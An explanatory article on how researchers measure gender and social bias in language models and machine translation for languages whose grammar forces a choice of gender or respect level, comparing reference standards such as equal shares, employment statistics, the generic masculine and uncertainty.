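# Measuring Social Bias in Languages Where Grammar Forbids a Neutral Choice

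## Languages that require a choice, and what English bias tests assume

The English sentence "I am emotional" does not show whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The Slovak translation does, because a man says *Som emotívny* and a woman says *Som emotívna*, and the adjective has no ordinary gender-neutral ending. To say "She is a doctor" in Hindi, a speaker must choose between a respectful form (*ve chikitsak hain*) and a plain one (*vaha chikitsak hai*), as Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*. English speakers can also show respect, for instance by using a title, but the grammar doesn't require them to choose. Both Hindi versions also lose the doctor's gender, because *ve* and *vaha* can each refer to a man or a woman.

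Differences like these complicate the measurement of social bias in language models, the programs behind chatbots and most current machine translation. Researchers designed most of the early tests for English, where a writer can often refer to a person without indicating gender or rank. Others have since extended those tests to languages where that option is missing or works differently.

An obligatory category is a distinction that a language's grammar forces speakers to mark. The linguist Roman Jakobson gave the idea its best-known wording in *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), where he wrote that languages "differ essentially in what they must convey" and not in what they may convey. To translate his example, "I hired a worker", into Russian, a translator needs to know whether the hiring was completed and whether the worker was a man or a woman, which the English leaves out.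 An English speaker might find the question about the worker's gender irrelevant or indiscreet, but a Russian speaker has to answer it to complete the sentence.

Jakobson also saw that translation is harder in one direction than the other. When the target language lacks a grammatical category, the translator can supply the meaning with an extra word, as in "two brothers" for a single Old Russian form. When only the target language has the category, the translator has to guess or spell out the options, and "She has either two or more than two brothers" is faithful but unnatural. Translating "I am emotional" into Slovak poses this second problem.

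### Gender, respect and noun class

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words in the sentence must agree with. Corbett, in *Number of Genders*, illustrates it with Russian. In *žurnal ležal* ("the magazine lay"), *kniga ležala* ("the book lay") and *pis'mo ležalo* ("the letter lay"), the verb's ending changes only because the nouns belong to different classes. Nouns for males follow the pattern of *žurnal* and nouns for females that of *kniga*, so a sentence about a person tends to reveal that person's gender. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has words for "boy" and "girl" but no gender system, because no other word agrees with them.

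A noun's grammatical gender does not always match the gender of the person it refers to. As Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues (2019) note in *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*, French *la personne* is feminine whatever the person's gender, and German *das Mädchen*, "the girl", is neuter.

English marks gender on its pronouns and hardly anywhere else. A listener can't tell from "my teacher" whether the teacher is a woman or a man until the speaker says "she" or "he". Corbett describes such pronoun-only systems as rare and English as typologically unusual, yet many bias tests started with English. Dutch and Norwegian fall in between, because their inanimate nouns have a gender but most of their words for people have one form for women and men.

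A genderless language has neither grammatical gender nor gendered pronouns. Finnish *hän oli arka* can mean "he was timid" or "she was timid". Turkish is also genderless, as is Basque apart from a few traces of gender. Speakers can still specify gender with a word such as Turkish *erkek*, "man". Genderless languages are fairly common. Somewhat over half of the 256 languages in Corbett's sample have no gender system, and Siewierska, in *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, found no gender in the free-standing pronouns of 254 of 378 languages. At the other extreme, speakers of Hausa, in Nigeria and Niger, use one word for "you" to a man and another to a woman.

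An honorific is a pronoun, verb form or ending that marks respect or social distance. In the Hindi sentence about the doctor, *ve* is the respectful "he or she" and *hain* is the form of "is" that goes with it, so two of the three words change. French has a simpler choice, between *tu* and *vous*. Helmbrecht's *Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns* covers only words for "you". Of its 207 languages, 49 have a two-way choice and 15 have a finer scale, while in 7 speakers mostly avoid the pronoun out of politeness. Marathi, an Indian language, has one form for family and intimates, others for people of higher status and another for priests, teachers and very formal occasions. Knowing the forms is not enough to choose between them, because conventions differ between languages. A French son-in-law addresses his mother-in-law as *vous*, while a German one says *du*. A test sentence that doesn't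 specify the relationship therefore lacks information a speaker needs to choose a form.

Swahili nouns fall into classes based partly on meaning but not on sex, and a noun's class determines agreement. In *m-toto m-dogo a-mefika* ("the little child arrived") and *ki-kapu ki-dogo ki-mefika* ("the little basket arrived"), the noun, adjective and verb each carry a class prefix. Most words for humans share one class, and many plant names share another. Corbett treats noun class systems as gender systems because the agreement works the same way. The distinction between noun class and sex-based gender still matters for bias testing, since nothing in the Swahili sentence shows whether the child is a boy or a girl.

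When words for people have masculine and feminine forms, speakers still need a form for a mixed group or a person whose gender they do not know. They usually use the generic masculine. French *lecteurs*, "readers", for example, is masculine but is meant to include women, though experiments cast doubt on whether readers understand it that way. Gygax and colleagues trace how grammarians promoted this convention. In seventeenth-century France, grammarians argued for the masculine by claiming that men were nobler. Writers at the time still commonly paired the two forms, as in *les auteurs et autrices*. German grammars began describing masculine nouns as having a generic sense only in the early twentieth century.

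*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 394 Icelandic occupation terms, of which 381 were masculine, eight feminine and five neuter. Icelanders generally use the masculine nouns for both women and men, so a masculine job title is poor evidence that the writer had a man in mind.

### What researchers mean by bias

*Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) defines social bias as inequality in what a model produces, or in how well it performs, when its input concerns different social groups. A stereotype is a generalisation about such a group. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses "stereotyping" for the spread of negative generalisations, but bias tests often include flattering ones too. The Slovak pair above comes from GEST, a collection of test sentences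 for English and nine Slavic languages that Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*. GEST covers 16 stereotypes, including the two in the paper's title.

Blodgett and colleagues distinguish representational harm from allocational harm. A system does representational harm when it portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. It does allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly. A translation program that always translates the English word "doctor" with a masculine noun does representational harm. If a recruiting program ranked women lower because a job advertisement used masculine nouns, the harm would be allocational. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, and only four proposed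 a way to measure or reduce it. Gamboa and colleagues found no studies of allocational harm in the work on languages other than English. They attribute this to a shortage of labelled data, which has left few systems in those languages that allocate resources or opportunities.

Blodgett and colleagues' larger complaint was that authors rarely explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom and why, even though calling a system biased is a value judgement. This complaint applies more strongly where grammar requires a choice of gender. An author writing in English can often treat a sentence without gender as an unbiased baseline, but one writing in Slovak has to decide which form, or mixture of forms, a fair system would produce, and the possible standards conflict.

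Researchers can look for bias in a model's internals or in its outputs. Bias in the internals is usually called *intrinsic*. Researchers measure it in embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, or in the probabilities the model assigns to sentences they supply. Bias in the outputs, such as translations, answers or stories, is usually called *extrinsic*. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), a study of Basque, uses the terms this way. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a model also uses those probabilities to generate text.

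Each approach has limitations. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) extended GEST to 30 European languages in *EuroGEST*. They chose sentence probabilities because such tests are easy to adapt to other languages, but they concede that the results do not predict whether a model will discriminate in a particular use. Translation tests resemble real use more closely, but they mostly work from a language that leaves gender unstated into one that requires it. In the survey by Gamboa and colleagues, 43 papers examined generated text, 35 compared probabilities and 32 measured embeddings.

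### Three assumptions that come from English

Many English tests use pairs of sentences meant to differ only in the social group they mark. Winogender and WinoBias, both from 2018, are influential examples. For instance, a researcher can compare the probabilities a model assigns to "He was timid" and "She was timid". Such tests make one or more of three assumptions: that a neutral form exists, that the paired sentences differ in one word, and that equal probability means no bias.

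The first assumption fails for "I am emotional" in Slovak, where either adjective ending assigns the speaker a gender. Even within one language, it can hold for one sentence and fail for another. In Italian examples from Rowe and colleagues, "I started my own company when I was 18" is neutral, but "I gave up easily without a fight" requires the speaker to choose between *arreso* and *arresa*.

French breaks the assumption that paired sentences can differ only in the word that marks gender. "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot" differ in one word, but the natural translations, *Les femmes sont bavardes* and *Les hommes sont bavards*, differ in two of their four words, and either change could cause a gap in probability. The version adapted for a French test instead uses *parlent à tort et à travers*, roughly "talk without thinking", which stays the same for both sexes. Finnish has the opposite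 problem. "He was timid" and "She was timid" both become *hän oli arka*, leaving nothing to compare. Test makers have replaced the pronouns with names or with words like "man" and "woman", or dropped the sentences, though a name may also suggest an age or a social background.

Icelandic words for occupations often have no counterpart in the other gender. GAMBIT+, a 2025 test of the programs that score translations, used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to write paired texts differing only in the gender of an occupation and of the words that agree with it. Ingimundarson and colleagues found an invented feminine for "writer" among the Icelandic results. For "nuclear power plant operator", both versions used the same made-up word, with "(fem.)" typed after one. "Professor" has no feminine, so the pair became the equivalent of "Sir Professor" and "Mrs Professor", with titles that Icelanders now rarely use.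 A check by Claude Sonnet 3.7 had put the accuracy of the Icelandic pairs at 86.75%, the lowest of the 11 languages. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect the true figure is even lower, although they did not do a full count.

Equal probability fails as a sign of fairness because many models have a masculine default, a general preference for masculine forms regardless of stereotype. Rowe and colleagues attribute it to masculine forms being more frequent in training text and often needing fewer tokens, the word pieces in which a model processes language. Suppose a model gives the masculine form a 70% share for "I am emotional" and a 90% share for "I am strong". A researcher who compared each share with 50% might conclude that the model links both emotion and strength with men. Comparing the two shares with each other shows the familiar stereotype that women are emotional and men are strong.

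Grammar can also distort measurements of bias in embeddings. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of Dutch, cites 2020 work showing that in languages such as German, most of the measured bias came from gender marking rather than social stereotypes. It adds that even Dutch, which marks gender less than German or Spanish does, causes serious difficulties for methods designed for English.

### Which languages have tests

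Gamboa and colleagues found 106 papers published by the end of 2024 on social bias in multilingual and non-English models. Their tests covered 67 languages, most often Chinese (30 tests), followed by Spanish, French, German and Arabic. Almost two thirds of the tests were in Indo-European languages. Of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, nine, including Swahili and Persian, had fewer than five tests each, and five, including Hausa and Javanese, had none. These gaps matter particularly for studying obligatory categories, because Hausa speakers choose "you" by the listener's gender, Javanese has elaborate levels of respect, and Swahili is a standard example of a noun-class language. Gender was a subject of 92 of the 106 papers, and the survey found far less on other kinds of bias.

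Translating an English test is the quick way to fill a gap, and 61 of the 106 papers used at least some adapted material. How well this works depends on who translates the test. Ingimundarson and colleagues audited general Icelandic benchmarks, not bias tests. In a sample of 250 items from a machine-translated common-sense test, none of the three annotators marked any item as valid. In a sample from another common-sense test, which people had translated and adapted, they found no severely flawed items.

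Newer work suggests that the shortage continues. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) covers 51 multilingual benchmarks of all kinds and 219 languages, but finds only about 25 dataset-language pairs that deal with safety or toxicity, nearly all for languages with plentiful data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages. Its developers ran no systematic bias checks, citing a lack of suitable benchmarks, and named Latvian, Lithuanian, Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian among the languages left out. EuroGEST already covered all five, so they could have tested at least for gender stereotypes, if not for political bias or toxicity.

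## What could count as an unbiased output

The English sentence "The receptionist answered the phone" doesn't specify the receptionist's gender. The Spanish noun *recepcionista* is the same for women and men, but the article differs, so a translator has to choose between *el recepcionista* and *la recepcionista*. Suppose a researcher collects 100 Spanish translations of sentences like this one and counts 90 masculine and 10 feminine. Suppose also that 89.3% of receptionists are women, the figure that *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* takes from Basque labour statistics.

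Whether those translations are biased depends on the reference standard, which is the form or distribution of forms the researcher compares them with. Some standards set the proportions of masculine and feminine forms across many outputs, such as an even split or a split that matches the shares of men and women in the workforce. Others set a rule for every output, such as following the language's convention, avoiding gender or showing both forms.

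### Equal shares and employment statistics

Under the simplest standard, a fair system would use masculine and feminine forms equally often for each occupation. Researchers have to count each occupation separately, because a system that made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man could still use both genders equally often overall. The standard requires no outside data, and the source sentence gives no reason to prefer one gender. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, add that translations that repeatedly link jobs with one gender can influence hiring and career choices.

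Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, count a translator as biased when it amplifies the gender segregation that already exists in occupations. They check for this by comparing translations with employment figures. They argue against requiring an equal split between male and female translations because most occupations are not half male and half female, so a translator that departs from 50:50 may only be reflecting society.

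Employment figures give a factual baseline, but they include the effects of any past discrimination. The researcher also has to choose a country and a year. In Greece, men made up 92.3% of legislators in 2014 and 56.2% in 2022. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found that Google Translate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used only masculine forms for legislators in Greek. That overstates men's share slightly compared with the 2014 figure and greatly compared with the 2022 figure.

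Much of the disagreement is about what a gendered form does in a translation. If *la recepcionista* is a guess about one unknown person, employment figures are relevant evidence. If it adds to readers' picture of who does the job, a fair picture may differ from today's workforce. If the aim is accurate guessing, always choosing the more common gender works better than matching the workforce's proportions. A system that always wrote *la recepcionista* would be right 89.3% of the time. One that wrote it in a random 89.3% of cases would be right about 81% of the time, because it would use the masculine for some women and the feminine for some men.

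### Farkas and Németh's optimal translator

Hungarian uses one pronoun, *ő*, for both "he" and "she". In April 2020 Farkas and Németh put 742 occupations into the pattern *ő egy orvos* ("he/she is a doctor") and translated the sentences into English with Google Translate. They left out occupations whose Hungarian names suggest a gender, such as *színésznő*, "actress". Google already offered both pronouns for single sentences in some languages, and added Hungarian during the study, but its document function still returned one pronoun per sentence.

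A program that gives the same answer every time cannot match a workforce that is 60% female. Farkas and Németh therefore compared Google Translate with an "optimal translator", which always picks the majority gender. For the 60% female job, the optimal translator writes "she" and receives 40 error points, one for each percentage point of the workforce that the pronoun doesn't fit. "He" would receive 60. With *E*ₜ for the error of the tested system and *E*ₒ for the optimal error, the bias score is

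*B* = (*E*ₜ − *E*ₒ) / *E*ₒ

Here "he" scores (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5, and "she" scores 0. In Hungary 73% of statisticians were women, but Google Translate wrote "he", which scores 1.7.

Farkas and Németh used three reference points: the 2011 Hungarian census, 2011 employment figures from the United States, and a survey of how Hungarians perceive occupations. They included both countries because the system's training text could have carried stereotypes from either society. For the survey, 1,000 adults rated occupations from "very masculine" to "very feminine", with 200 people rating each of 100 jobs.

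| Reference point | Occupations given the wrong pronoun | "He" where the reference favoured "she" | "She" where the reference favoured "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US employment figures | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian perceptions (100 jobs) | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

Most errors went in the same direction regardless of the reference. Google Translate used "he" for 79% of the occupations, and adding an adjective raised that share, to as much as 91% for "very bad". In some cases, capitalising the first letter or dropping the Hungarian article could change the pronoun.

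Farkas and Németh concluded that the translations were closer to people's perceptions than to employment statistics. For the surveyed jobs, the pronoun was wrong 20% of the time when compared with the survey and 30% when compared with the census. They suggest that training text records what people think about jobs, and that perceptions change more slowly than the workforce. Only 20% of survey respondents said they had based their judgments on the numbers of men and women in a job.

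A default to "he" could also explain why the output looked closer to perceptions than to the census. The 17 jobs that wrongly received "he" were half of those that respondents saw as feminine, so the survey classed only about 34 of the 100 jobs as feminine. Farkas and Németh had tried to choose equal numbers of male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. A program that always wrote "he", using no information about particular jobs, would therefore have been wrong on about 34 jobs by the survey and about 50 by the census.

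Public perception is a flawed standard of fairness because a system that perfectly reproduced popular stereotypes would count as unbiased. It is more useful for helping researchers work out where a system's choices come from. Farkas and Németh calculated their survey score by giving stronger ratings more weight, then dividing the feminine total by the sum of all the ratings, so the score isn't a share of respondents. A job that every respondent called "somewhat feminine" would score 100% feminine, the same as one that everyone called "very feminine".

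Farkas and Németh define bias as amplifying segregation, yet their optimal translator presents a job that is 60% female as entirely female. They accept this because no system that gives one fixed answer can do better on their error measure. For a system that can vary its answers, such as a language model that samples its words at random, a researcher could set a target of 60% female translations instead.

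### The GRAPE score and its uneven ceiling

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues built a score for that purpose. GRAPE, short for Gender Ratio Probabilities, compares the share of masculine or feminine forms in a set of translations with a reference share. If *p* is the observed share of one gender and *r* is its reference share, then

GRAPE = (*p* − *r*) / *r* = *p* / *r* − 1

A score of 0 means the form's share matches the reference share, and a score of 1 means it is twice the reference share. The researcher chooses the reference share *r*, which is 0.5 for both genders if equal shares are assumed and varies by occupation if it comes from employment statistics.

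Since *p* cannot exceed 1, the highest possible score is 1/*r* − 1, and the lowest is always −1. With equal shares, scores for both genders range from −1 to 1, but with employment statistics the ranges can be very different. Men make up 10.7% of the receptionists in the example, so a system that made every receptionist a man would have the highest possible masculine score, 1/0.107 − 1, or about 8.3. A system that made every receptionist a woman would have the highest possible feminine score, 1/0.893 − 1, or about 0.12.

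Some of that gap is reasonable, because making everyone masculine misrepresents far more of the workforce than making everyone feminine. But 8.3 is about 70 times 0.12, while the women outnumber the men only about 8 to 1. An earlier version of *Assumed Identities* also defined the plain difference *p* − *r*, which would give the same two systems scores of 0.893 and 0.107, a ratio of about 8 to 1.

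The ceiling also affects comparisons between jobs. In the Basque study, receptionists had a masculine score of 7.7 in Spanish, and housekeepers, who were 96.5% female, had 23.4. The formula implies that about 93% of translations were masculine for receptionists and 85% for housekeepers, so the job with the higher score had the lower masculine share. Nurses had a feminine score of 0.18 in Spanish, which counts as very weak overrepresentation in the study, but a job that was 85% female would score about 0.18 if every translation were feminine. Readers need the observed and reference shares as well as the score.

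To test the method, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write nearly 10,000 short English texts that mention an occupation without indicating gender. Six systems, including Google Translate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and EuroLLM-1.7B, translated the texts into French and Greek. Claude then identified the gender of each occupation in the translations; its accuracy was over 98% in a separate check. In Greek, Google Translate used one gender in more than 80% of the translations for 427 occupations, and stayed between 30% and 70% for only five. The most balanced system, the larger of two versions of the open translation model NLLB, exceeded 80% for 285 occupations and stayed between 30% and 70% for 93.

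They also correlated each system's share of feminine forms, across 59 groups of occupations, with women's share of the workforce and with ratings of how feminine people considered the jobs. The correlation with the ratings was higher in 11 of 12 comparisons and equal in the other. This is better evidence than Farkas and Németh's error counts, because a uniform preference for masculine forms doesn't affect a correlation. But the differences were small, at 0.13 or less, and the ratings came from a study published in 1975.

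### The language's own convention

A translator who writes *el recepcionista* as a generic masculine is following a rule of Spanish, not guessing that the receptionist is a man. The rule gives a definite answer for each sentence without statistics. But readers may not take the masculine to include women, and a standard that accepts every masculine form doesn't account for the harm of leaving women out of the text.

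Translation systems do not apply the generic masculine consistently. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found that nurses, midwives and cleaners were among the occupations that the systems most often made feminine. If the generic masculine counts as unbiased, a masculine form for "engineer" is not evidence of bias, but a feminine form for "nurse" is, because the system has departed from the rule only for jobs stereotypically associated with women.

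For honorifics, custom is a more natural standard than equal shares. Addressing half of all strangers as *tu* and the other half as *vous* would not make a French system fair. In the Hindi sentence about the doctor, a researcher would first ask which form speakers normally use for doctors, and then whether the system uses it equally for women and men. If the system used the respectful form for male doctors and the plain one for female doctors, custom could excuse the difference only if the custom itself were unequal. The researcher would then have to decide whether to accept that custom as the standard.

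### Keeping the uncertainty

A system should not be confident about a person's gender when the context doesn't indicate it. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026) turned this idea into two conditions in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. When the context makes the gender clear, an unbiased model should assign the correct gender a higher probability than the wrong one. When the context leaves the gender open, the model should be more uncertain than when it is clear.

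They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 when every outcome is the same and rises as the outcomes become more varied. For each English sentence they drew 128 translations at random from the model's own probabilities. Counting masculine and feminine nouns would have missed gender marked on verbs and adjectives, so they used a version of entropy that takes account of how similar whole sentences are. A translation has high surprisal if it resembles few of the others, and the entropy is the average surprisal. They then compared clear sentences with ambiguous ones:

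Δ*H* = (*H*clear − *H*ambiguous) / ½(*H*clear + *H*ambiguous)

A negative Δ*H* is the desired result. Many of the test sentences came from WinoMT, a translation test that combines Winogender and WinoBias. In one set, a mechanic called to say that "he", "she" or "they" had completed the repair. The Spanish translations from OPUS-MT, a family of freely available translation models, had entropies of 0.75 for "he", 1.64 for "she" and 0.74 for "they". The average for "he" and "she", the two clear sentences, is about 1.2, so Δ*H* is about +0.47, a sign of bias. The translations also fit that reading, since every mechanic was masculine for "they" and only 43 of the 128 were feminine even for "she".

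Across WinoMT, Tower+ 9B, a 2025 language model that is strong at translation, was more uncertain about ambiguous sentences in all four languages tested. OPUS-MT and the older multilingual model M2M100 were more uncertain about them in Ukrainian and Russian but less so in Spanish and French. The paper overstates Tower+'s advantage. It lists the model's French score as −0.74, which is the simple difference between entropies of 2.72 and 3.46, but the formula gives −0.24. In Russian, the formula puts M2M100 ahead of Tower+, with −0.22 compared to −0.14.

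This standard's main advantage is that it separates uncertainty about gender from other variation in a model's wording. It also needs no employment data. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested the method on WinoMT sentences where the gender is clear and found that models with better surprisal scores also produced the correct gender more often (a rank correlation of −0.84, where lower surprisal scores are better). They found no significant relationship on a second test, mGeNTE, where the alternative translations used neutral wording instead of the wrong gender. Neither test covers ambiguous sentences, which have no correct gender to compare with.

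Entropy does not show which gender a model prefers. If only the article varied, 90 masculine and 10 feminine receptionists would have an entropy of 0.47 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two forms. A set with 89.3% feminine forms would have almost the same entropy, 0.49 bits. This can be useful. One version of OPUS-MT, altered using other researchers' method to reduce bias, made every ambiguous Ukrainian mechanic feminine. The entropy fell, so by this measure the change was not an improvement. But a researcher who wants to know whether women or men are missing also has to look at the share of each gender.

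The user may not benefit from a model's uncertainty, because many systems show only the most probable translation. If a model gives *el recepcionista* a probability of 51%, such a system will print it every time, just as it would at 99%.

### Neutral wording, both forms and asking

A system can sometimes avoid choosing a gender by rewording the sentence neutrally. This keeps the gender open, as the English does, and doesn't exclude people who are neither women nor men. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues call this the desired behaviour, but some languages make it difficult, and a paraphrase can change the meaning. For example, *el personal de recepción*, "the reception staff", avoids specifying the receptionist's gender but loses the detail that one person answered the phone.

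GRAPE leaves neutral translations out of its shares, so a system that gives mostly neutral translations can score worse than one that gives mostly masculine ones. Under equal shares, a system that reworded 98 of the 100 sentences and used the masculine in the other two would have a masculine score of 1, the worst possible, while the system with 90 masculine and 10 feminine translations would score 0.8.

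Showing both the masculine and feminine forms tells users that the source was ambiguous and lets them choose. Slator's *Apple and USC Propose Solution for Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a 2024 news report, describes a method that detects ambiguous people in the source and offers every combination of masculine and feminine. The number of versions doubles with each ambiguous person, so five people produce 32. Many programs, such as those that display subtitles, also have room for only one translation. Offering both forms still leaves out people whom neither form describes.

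If the user knows the receptionist's gender, the system can use the matching form. The case for this standard is strongest when the text concerns a real person, because a wrong form misdescribes them. When this information is missing, a chatbot can ask, though frequent questions would be tiresome and the user may not know the answer. A job advertisement describes nobody in particular, so there is no gender to ask about. Refusing to translate would avoid a wrong guess but, as Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues note, would make the system less useful.

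### One hundred receptionists

The table applies each standard to the 90 masculine and 10 feminine translations. The public perception score of 95% feminine for the job is an assumption, because no Spanish survey supplies one here.

| Standard | What a fair set of 100 would contain | Verdict on 90 masculine and 10 feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 masculine, 50 feminine | 40 too many masculine; masculine GRAPE 0.8 |
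| Employment statistics, matched | 11 masculine, 89 feminine | 79 too many masculine; masculine GRAPE 7.4 |
| Employment statistics, best single guess | 100 feminine | 90 too many masculine; Farkas and Németh's score averages 6.6 |
| Public perception (assumed) | 5 masculine, 95 feminine | 85 too many masculine; masculine GRAPE 17 |
| Generic masculine | 100 masculine | 10 departures from the convention |
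| Uncertainty kept | More variation than in sentences with a clear gender | Depends on the clear sentences |
| Neutral rewording | 100 without gender | All 100 fail |
| Both forms | 100 showing *el* and *la* | All 100 fail |
| Stated gender, or asking | The person's own gender, or a question | Unknown without the person's gender; all 100 fail if the system should have asked |

The uncertainty result requires 100 random translations of one ambiguous sentence, along with versions that make the gender clear. Suppose the system always translates "he" and "she" correctly, and its translations of the ambiguous sentence split 90 to 10 between the genders. The clear sentences have a gender entropy of 0 and the ambiguous one has 0.47, so Δ*H* is −2, the best possible score. A 99 to 1 split would also score −2. If the system still handled "he" perfectly but made 40% of the "she" sentences masculine,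 the average entropy of the clear sentences would rise to 0.49, and the same 90 to 10 split would narrowly fail. Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe equal probabilities as the ideal for ambiguous sentences, but their second condition doesn't require them.

A developer cannot satisfy all of these standards at once. Cutting the number of masculine translations from 90 to 50 would satisfy equal shares and bring the system closer to the workforce, but 40 more translations would depart from the generic masculine. Cutting it further to 11 would match the workforce but violate equal shares again, this time in favour of women.

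The example has too many masculine forms whether the reference is equal shares, employment statistics or perceptions. For a male-dominated job, the choice of reference can change even the direction of the measured bias. Farkas and Németh's respondents gave carpenters a masculinity score of 98%. If a system translated "carpenter" 90 times as masculine and 10 times as feminine, it would have a strong masculine bias relative to equal shares, but GRAPE would show a feminine excess of 4 with the survey score as the reference.

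A standard that specifies what share of translations should use each gender cannot establish whether a single translation is biased. A system that matched the workforce exactly would still write *el recepcionista* about 11 times in 100, and nothing in the source sentence determines which 11, so one masculine translation is compatible with a fair system. If the system chose independently each time, three in a row would occur only about once in 800 tries, so a large bias can become apparent after a few translations. Smaller differences take many more to detect. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had an average of 22.5 texts per occupation, enough to detect a system that nearly always uses one gender, but for shares near 50%, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way.

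A single translation can, however, break a rule about individual outputs. *El recepcionista* is wrong if the user has said that the receptionist is a woman, and it breaks any rule that requires neutral wording or both forms. A system that matched the proportions of men and women in the job but ignored what users told it would still refer to about one in nine female receptionists as *el recepcionista*.

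## How people read masculine, paired and neutral forms

Under the generic masculine standard, *el recepcionista* counts as unbiased, but it is neutral in effect only if readers think of a woman about as readily as a man. Psychologists have tested masculine forms like it for decades, and much of their work concerns German and French.

### Does the generic masculine include women?

Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2008), in *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted*, had university students read pairs of sentences in French, German or English. The first sentence introduced a group with a role noun, a word that describes people by what they do, as in "The spies came out of the meeting room". The second mentioned men or women in the group, as in "It was obvious that one of the women was really angry". The students decided whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation. Of the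 36 role nouns, 12 had a male stereotype, 12 had a female one and 12 had neither. The French and German nouns were all in the masculine plural.

The English readers accepted a continuation more often when its gender matched the stereotype of the role. The French and German readers accepted continuations about men more often, whatever the stereotype. They did so even for the group of nouns that included beauticians, a job that German-speaking raters had put at only 11% male. Because the readers in each language were different people, the comparison across languages is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the form within one language.

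Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues (2009), in *Some grammatical rules are more difficult than others*, suggest that the order in which children learn the rules is partly responsible. Children in French-speaking Switzerland learn at seven or eight that masculine nouns usually go with men, but don't properly encounter the generic use until ten or eleven. Even adults who know the rule may not apply it. In a 1984 experiment on English cited in the review, 84% of college students knew that "his" could refer to anyone. When they wrote a story about a character introduced as "he" or "his", the character was female in only 21% of the stories.

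The review also describes a French experiment in which students judged whether a mother, for example, could belong to a group of *infirmiers*, "nurses" in the masculine. They accepted men more readily than women, and the gap widened when some of the other role nouns appeared in the feminine. Translation systems produce a similar mixture when they use feminine forms for nurses and cleaners and masculine forms for most other jobs. If readers react to these translations in the same way, a few stereotyped feminine forms could make them more likely to read the remaining masculine forms as referring to men.

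*Examining the glottal stop as a mark of gender-inclusive language in German* (2024), a larger experiment, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In it, 937 native speakers listened to sentence pairs about groups with no strong stereotype, such as athletes. A third of the design used the masculine form (*Sportler*), a third used the feminine (*Sportlerinnen*), and a third used a recent spoken form that inserts a glottal stop, a brief catch in the voice, before the feminine ending. The researchers told all listeners that the form they would hear referred to both women and men.

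| Form heard | Accepted a continuation about women | Accepted a continuation about men |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 78.3% | 87.2% |
| Glottal stop | 88.4% | 78.1% |
| Feminine, used generically | 89.2% | 58.4% |

Listeners accepted women after a masculine noun almost four times in five, so it is too strong to say that the masculine means men. But they accepted men about nine percentage points more often, even though they knew the intended meaning. The convention of using the masculine for everyone does seem to have some effect, because listeners rejected men after a feminine noun far more often than they rejected women after a masculine one. Response times showed a significant gender bias only for the feminine, not for the masculine or the glottal stop. An earlier experiment with 253 people found the same pattern of acceptances.

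*Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men than for Women?*, a study of Polish, reviews research on masculine nouns and pronouns. It describes the larger body of work as showing that masculine generics bring men to mind more than women, but it also cites two null results.

### Pairs, stars and neutral nouns

German writers can avoid the generic masculine by naming both groups (*Politikerinnen und Politiker*), capitalising the I of the feminine ending (*PolitikerInnen*) or inserting an asterisk, the gender star (*Politiker\*innen*), which is also intended to include nonbinary people. Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024) compared these forms in twelve laboratories in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, a preregistered repeat of a 2001 experiment that had only 90 participants.

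Participants thought they were taking part in a survey about media and celebrities. They had to name three politicians, three singers and so on, and the researchers counted the women. In the direct replication, 1,479 people named three people in each of four categories. Of the 12 names, an average of 2.5 were women after the masculine, 3.6 after the pair and 5.5 after the capital I. The combined effect of the two alternatives was *d* = 0.84, where *d* is the difference between group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The original study had found 0.59. Most of the increase came from the capital I, which had an effect of 1.37, compared with 0.51 for the pair alone.

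The full sample of 2,697 people covered six categories and added the gender star and a neutral prompt, which asked for persons in a field such as politics. People named about 19% more women after the neutral prompt than after the masculine, 40% more after the pair and 55% more after the star. They named twice as many after the capital I, partly because some people misunderstood the question. Of those who saw the capital I, 8% named only women, and most of them said they had taken the question to be about women. Of those who saw the masculine, 12% named no women.

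Brohmer and colleagues then excluded 127 people who had named only one gender because they thought the question asked for it. The remaining participants still named more women in response to the alternatives than to the masculine, but the masculine and the neutral prompt no longer differed significantly. Much of the shortage of women therefore comes from something other than the masculine ending, perhaps the participants' impression that men were more prominent in every category except singers. The exclusion may go too far, though, because taking a masculine noun to mean only men is one way a generic masculine can fail.

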